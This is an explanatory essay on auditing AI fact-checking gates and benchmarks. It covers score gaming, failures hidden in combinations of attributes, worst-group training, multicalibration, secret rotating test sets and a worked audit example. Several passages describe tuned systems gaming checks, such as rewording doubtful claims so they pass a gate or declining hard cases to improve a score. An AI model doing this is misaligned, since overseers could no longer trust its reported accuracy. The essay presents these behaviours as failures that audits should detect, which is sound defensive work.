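A verifier who finds a weak category usually reports it so that the developers will fix it. People then use the category's score to tune and select systems, and they can raise the score without removing the weakness. Suppose a verifier reports that a fact-checking gate passes too many wrong numerical claims, where a numerical claim is any claim that contains digits. A system tuned to get its text past the gate may then switch from "sales rose 94%" to "sales almost doubled". The gate's score on numerical claims improves because the doubtful claims have moved to another category.

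Wang and Huang describe a general pattern in which developers fix one kind of gaming and new kinds appear in qualities nobody was measuring. They compare it to regulatory arbitrage, where financial firms move business to where the rules are weakest, but they give no data on how often the pattern occurs. Publishing the categories can still be right, because a developer who works through a good list will fix real problems, but the risk remains in whatever the list leaves out.

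### Failures that appear only in combination

A list can cover every attribute and still miss a failure. Consider a gate whose test has equal numbers of four kinds of claim. Each claim is either numerical or not, and its source is either a table or ordinary prose. These are the shares of claims that the gate judges correctly:

| | Source is a table | Source is prose | Both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
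| Numerical | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Not numerical | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Both kinds | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A gate could match figures in tables exactly and read prose well when a claim has no figure, but often pick the wrong figure out of a paragraph and misread tables when a claim has no figure. A verifier who scores tables, prose, claims with figures and claims without figures separately gets 80% for each and sees no weak category, even though the gate is wrong 40% of the time on the two weak combinations, which make up half of all claims.

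Tuning can produce this pattern while every published score rises. If the gate's accuracy goes from 80% in all four groups to 100%, 62%, 62% and 100%, the overall score and all four single-attribute scores rise to 81%, even though accuracy falls by 18 points on half of the claims.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a classifier gives a positive decision only to black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, men and women each get positive decisions half the time, and so do black and white people, even though black women and white men never get one.

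Exact cancellation like this is contrived, but milder versions occur in practice. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making classifiers fair often met the requirement for each attribute separately but failed it for combinations of attributes.

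### Why nobody can check every combination

Checking all pairs of attributes would have exposed the faulty gate, but some failures can appear only when three or more attributes are combined. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 760 pairs of conditions, which a computer can score in moments. The number of combinations of all the attributes is about a million for 20 attributes and about a trillion for 40.

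The amount of data is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Kearns and colleagues measure how serious a failure is by

share of cases in the group × |group's rate − overall rate|

and require this to stay below a limit γ for every group. The number of cases needed to estimate it then grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, not the number of combinations. This works because small groups count for little. In the example, each weak group has 25% of the claims and falls 20 points short, which gives 0.05. A group with 1% of the claims, all judged wrongly, gives only 0.008. A limit of 0.01 would therefore catch the larger groups and ignore a complete failure in the small one.

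Computing time is the harder problem. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group that breaks the limit is equivalent to a known learning problem. For a gate, this means predicting from the attributes alone whether the gate's verdict will be right. If a simple rule can predict this better than chance, the cases it picks out (or the remaining ones) form a group with unusual accuracy. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no program can always find such a rule quickly, even if the rule only joins conditions with "and".

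The four-group example shows one reason why shortcuts fail. A program might look for the single attribute that best predicts errors and then add a second one. Here neither attribute predicts errors by itself, so the program may stop without choosing either. Only a program that tries pairs will find the weak groups. If a failure depends on a combination of ten attributes, knowing any nine of them may not help predict it.

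The proof concerns the worst case, but approximate methods often work on real data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to search for unfair groups in crime data with 18 protected attributes. A verifier can reasonably check all pairs, check triples where there are enough cases, and use an approximate search for the rest. If the search finds no weak group, the verifier should report only that, because one may still exist.

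The verifier also has to limit which groups count. Every imperfect gate has a group with 0% accuracy, made up of the claims it got wrong. A group is informative only if it can be described without knowing which claims the gate got wrong.

### Training on the worst group

A developer who knows the important groups can train a system to do well on the weakest one. Ordinary training adjusts the system to reduce its average loss, where loss is a number that measures how wrong its answers are. If L₁ to Lₙ are the average losses in n groups and w₁ to wₙ are the groups' shares of the data, the two methods are:

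ordinary training: minimise w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

worst-group training: minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary training with worst-group training on photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, on faces, and on pairs of sentences where the network had to decide whether one followed from the other. For the results in the table, ordinary training ran to completion with standard settings, while the researchers stopped worst-group training early.

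| Data | Ordinary, average accuracy | Ordinary, worst group | Worst-group training, average accuracy | Worst-group training, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Faces | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 12 to 47 points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4. Early stopping alone doesn't explain the gain, because models trained the ordinary way and stopped early scored only 6.7%, 25.0% and 66.0% on their worst groups. On the bird images, a strong penalty on large network weights worked better than early stopping, reaching 84.6% on the worst group and lowering average accuracy by only 0.7 points.

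Without early stopping or a strong penalty, worst-group training brought no gain on faces and less than a point on sentence pairs. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group, and minimizing the worst group's loss was little different from minimizing the average loss. The networks still did badly on new examples from the rare groups.

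At best, the method ensures a low loss on the training examples of every listed group. Even in the bird network with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. The amount added for a group of 100 is ten times that for a group of 10,000, so training gives small groups more weight.

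The method also needs a group label for every training example, and it does nothing for groups outside the list. If a developer lists only numerical claims, other claims, tables and prose, the faulty gate has an error rate of 20% in every listed group. Training can lower the largest of these rates without fixing the particular combinations that fail. If one group's labels are so unreliable that no system can get below 30% errors there, error rates in all the other groups can also rise to 30% without changing the quantity that training minimises.

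These experiments used networks much smaller than today's language models, so the sizes of the gains and costs may not carry over.

### Multicalibration

Another approach corrects the system's confidence in its verdicts without changing the verdicts themselves. A system is calibrated if 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of a large family of groups, including groups that overlap.

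Let f be the gate's confidence in a verdict, and let Y be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Multicalibration requires

|average of (Y − f) over cases in group g with f = v| ≤ α

for every group g in the family and every confidence level v, apart from a small share of cases. The developer chooses the tolerance α.

If the gate in the four-group example gives 80% confidence to every verdict, it is perfectly calibrated overall and for each attribute, but off by 20 points within each combination. If the family includes the combinations, the gate has to report 100% confidence for two groups and 60% for the other two. It still gets 40% of the claims in the weak groups wrong, but the developer can now send those claims to a person.

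Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, describe a simple way to do this:

1. For each group and confidence level, compute the average error Δ, which is the mean of Y − f, and the share s of all cases that it covers.
2. Find the group and level with the largest s × Δ².
3. Add Δ to the confidence of those cases.
4. Repeat until the corrections stop helping on data set aside for checking.

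Each correction lowers the mean squared error of the confidence scores by exactly s × Δ² on the data used to compute the correction. In the example, each of the four 20-point corrections lowers the error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, so together they reduce it from 0.16 to 0.12. The squared error can't go below zero, so the process must end.

This is also why multicalibration, unlike worst-group training, need not make predictions worse on average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any chosen set of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has a squared error less than 6α above that of the best one in the set. The bound is only useful for small α. At α = 0.05 it allows an extra squared error of 0.3, which is more than the total squared error of a program that always answers 50% (at most 0.25).

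The number of labelled cases in their proof grows as 1/α^5.5, so halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45. This is an upper limit, so real data may need far fewer. Computing time is again a problem for large families, because learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as the learning problem behind group auditing.

The method seems to help in practice. In Liu and Wu's tests on AI-written biographies, confidence scores that were reliable over all claims were unreliable for particular groups of people. Adding group information made the scores more reliable within groups, and they stayed reliable overall.

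The largest trial is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that finds the groups itself from a list of attributes. In live comparisons, it did significantly better than a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another Meta platform, it improved log loss for 88.7% and the area under the precision–recall curve for 76.7%, both measures of prediction quality. These are the company's own figures. The method runs in several rounds, which makes it easy to fit noise, so it stops when results on held-out data get worse.

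Making a gate more reliable may also mean that it removes more of the text. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) studied filters that delete doubtful claims until the remaining text has a 90% chance of containing no error. The standard filter met that target only on average, and its output was much less reliable on subjects that were probably rare in the model's training data. On medical questions, it also deleted 76% of the claims. With a better confidence score and a method that can meet the target within chosen groups, the filter still deleted 61%. Keeping at least 70% of the claims in most answers required lowering the target to between 50% and 85%, depending on the question.

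Multicalibration does not protect groups outside the family it was fitted to. If the labels are biased, the corrected scores will match the biased labels. The correction is also based on a particular set of cases, so confidence scores can become misleading when a writing system starts rewording claims until they pass.

### Private and changing tests

Worst-group training and multicalibration both need a list of groups, and developers can learn which groups a verifier checks. A verifier can respond by keeping part of the test secret. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this works. It addresses a broader problem than leaked questions, since a developer who knows only which subjects a test covers can still concentrate on those subjects and neglect the rest.

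In their model, a developer builds a system before the verifier picks one task at random and publishes the score. The developer wants a high score on average, and so maximises

π₁S₁ + π₂S₂ + … + πₙSₙ

where Sᵢ is the system's score on task i and πᵢ is the probability, in the developer's opinion, that the verifier will pick it. Society wants the same sum with each task weighted by how much it matters to users. If the test is public and fixed, π is zero for everything outside it and the developer gains nothing by working on those tasks. If the developer thinks that any important task could come up, in proportion to its importance, the system that maximises the expected score is also the best one for users.

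Like the teacher who examines three topics out of 30, the verifier doesn't need a test for every area, as long as the developer thinks any of them could come up.

The argument depends on the developer overestimating the verifier. A developer who correctly guesses that the secret test resembles the usual public ones will prepare for those. Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting loss to users is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's expectations and the tasks' true importance. B is the largest possible difference between two systems' scores on a task, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. For scores between 0 and 1, this limit can exceed the full range of scores once the distance passes 0.25, so it guarantees little unless the developer's expectations are close to the tasks' true importance.

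Secrecy also wears off. If the verifier reveals k tasks in each round, the developer has seen kt tasks after t rounds. Starting from expectations that match what users need, the limit on the loss grows in proportion to

kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of possible tasks. With N = 400 and weekly rounds, this fraction reaches 12% after a year if the verifier reveals one task a week, and 68% with 16 a week. The formula treats the developer's initial expectations as worth N observed tasks. A developer who starts out less certain would learn the pattern sooner.

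Writing new questions on the same subjects doesn't solve this, because the developer has learned which subjects come up. The verifier must also change the mix of subjects. Truong and colleagues suggest finding gaps by collecting users' reports of failures, reviewing which languages or skills the test covers too little, and checking whether rankings change with the choice of tasks. In their model, the verifier replaces a share ρ of the mix in each round and puts the new tasks where the gaps are largest. With ρ = 10%, 12% of the original mix is left after 20 rounds.

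In a simulation of 200 rounds, with tasks based on the public multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, the loss to users kept growing when the mix of tasks stayed the same, and it grew faster when the verifier revealed more tasks. When the mix changed, the loss rose at first and then declined. The simulated developers behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so the simulation checks the mathematics but doesn't show how real companies would respond.

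### The case for fixed public tests

A random test with few tasks gives noisy scores. If a system's scores have a standard deviation of σ across tasks, the average over k tasks has a standard error of about σ/√k. With σ = 20 points, the standard error is 20 points for one task, 5 for 16 tasks and 2 for 100. A buyer choosing between two systems that differ by 3 points would learn almost nothing from a 16-task score.

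Truong and colleagues give a formula for the best compromise, which minimises the sum of the squared noise and the limit on the loss from leakage:

σ²/k + k/(ρN + k)

With 400 tasks, ρ = 10% and σ = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best whole number is k = 1, but this gives the published score a standard error of 20 points, which is too large for almost any use. The formula gives this answer because squaring makes the noise look small (0.2² = 0.04), and because it compares the noise with an upper limit on the leakage loss, which may be far above the real loss. The formula shows the direction of the trade-off, but a verifier should not use it to choose a sample size.

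A changing mix also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for evaluations that fix the versions of what they compare. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many readers would therefore see a noisy private score with no indication of how noisy it is. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders have less chance to audit a private test. Adding new tasks is also slow. HELM, a public collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

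These are good reasons to keep a public test, but they don't make it safe to approve a system on public scores alone. A verifier can use a fixed public part to compare systems over time and a private part to decide on release. When the mix of tasks changes, the verifier can run the old and new systems on both versions of the test to separate a change in the system from a change in the test. An outside body can hold a sealed copy of the private part, and the verifier can publish tasks after retiring them.

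### An audit procedure

An audit can combine these ideas in six steps, each of which detects one form of gaming and misses another.

| Step | Gaming it detects | Gaming it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the denominator and keep rejected and unanswered cases | Declining hard cases, or dropping them from the count | Avoiding hard claims when writing, so that they never reach the count |
| Record the categories before looking at scores | Choosing the breakdown that looks best | Sacrificing a category that nobody recorded |
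| Compare each category before and after optimisation, with an unoptimised control | Raising the average at the expense of a category | Exploiting a flaw that the old version exploited equally |
| Score a sample with an independent measure of the target | Copying the mistakes of the usual scorer | Producing errors that the independent judges also overlook |
| Reserve undisclosed categories | Improving only on the published list | Preparing for hidden categories that the developer has guessed |
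| Set a release rule on the interval of the worst category | Hiding a bad category in an average, or passing it on a lucky small sample | Submitting many versions until one passes |

This invented case applies all six. A publisher uses AI to summarise companies' annual accounts, and a gate checks every claim. The developer has tuned the gate's instructions on a test with four categories of claim (numerical table, numerical prose, non-numerical table and non-numerical prose), each containing 300 wrong and 300 right claims. A language model supplied the labels. The developer reports that the false acceptance rate fell from 8.0% to 5.1%.

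The verifier first recalculates the share of wrong claims that the tuned gate accepted. The developer's figure of 5.1% is 60 of 1,176 wrong claims and leaves out 24 others on which the gate gave no verdict. The publisher's software releases such claims, so the verifier counts them as accepted, which gives 84 of 1,200, or 7.0%. The old gate gave a verdict on every claim, so its rate stays at 8.0%. The verifier also decides to count a wrong claim as accepted if any rewording of it passes.

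Before computing any breakdown, the verifier writes down both attributes, their four combinations and the release rule, and gives a dated copy to someone outside the project. The rule requires the upper end of the 95% interval for the false acceptance rate to be at most 10% in every category. The tuned gate's false acceptance rate is 7% for each attribute on its own, but 12% in two of the combinations.

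The developer measured the old gate in January and the tuned one in June, so the verifier runs the old gate again in June as an unoptimised control.

| Wrong claims accepted | Old gate, January | Old gate, June | Tuned gate, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, table | 8% | 8% | 2% |
| Numerical, prose | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| Not numerical, table | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| Not numerical, prose | 8% | 8% | 2% |

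For numerical claims from prose, most of the rise happened without any tuning. The gate's search program had lost access to a news archive. For non-numerical claims from tables, the control didn't change, so the tuning probably caused the whole rise. The developer needs to restore the archive to address the first rise and revise the instructions to address the second.

The 2% figures rely on the language model's labels. The verifier asks accountants to check half of the 300 numerical table claims that the model labelled correct, without seeing the gate's verdicts. They find that 10 of the 150 are wrong, because the model had accepted figures from the wrong year's column. The tuned gate accepted eight of these and the old gate four. Scaling these counts up to all 300 claims gives a false acceptance rate of about 6.9% for the tuned gate and 10.0% for the old one. Tuning still helped, but by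 about 3 percentage points instead of 6. A similar check of non-numerical prose claims finds no wrong labels. Accountants also make mistakes, and specialists in an earlier example mislabelled many difficult claims, so the verifier has two accountants check each claim separately.

The verifier has also kept one category secret. It covers claims that compare two periods and includes 150 wrong examples. The tuned gate accepts 27 of these (18%), while the old gate accepts 15 (10%). The instructions had improved the gate on some published categories but made it worse on this one. After the decision, the verifier reveals the category so that the developer can fix the weakness, and chooses another secret category for the next audit.

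The upper ends of the tuned gate's intervals are:

- 3.6% for non-numerical claims from prose
- about 10.5% for numerical claims from tables, allowing for the labels that nobody has rechecked
- 15.7% for each of the other two combinations
- 24.1% for comparisons between periods

The tuned gate fails the rule, and the old gate would too, since even a rate of 8% on 300 claims has an interval with an upper end of 11.1%. After confirming the result on new claims, the publisher could use the tuned gate alone for non-numerical prose claims that don't compare periods, and have people check everything else.

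Under this strict rule, a gate tested on 300 wrong claims in a category can accept at most 21 of them. A good gate that accepts 5% of wrong claims in the long run in each of ten categories would fail in at least one category about 40% of the time. The verifier can reduce such failures by testing more claims in every category and fixing the number in advance.

Repeated submissions make it easier for a bad gate to pass, but adding categories does not, because the gate has to pass in all of them. A gate whose true rate is exactly 10% in one category has just under a 5% chance of passing there. If the developer submits 20 such versions, each tested on new claims, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%. The verifier should therefore limit the number of submissions or require a wider interval for each additional one.
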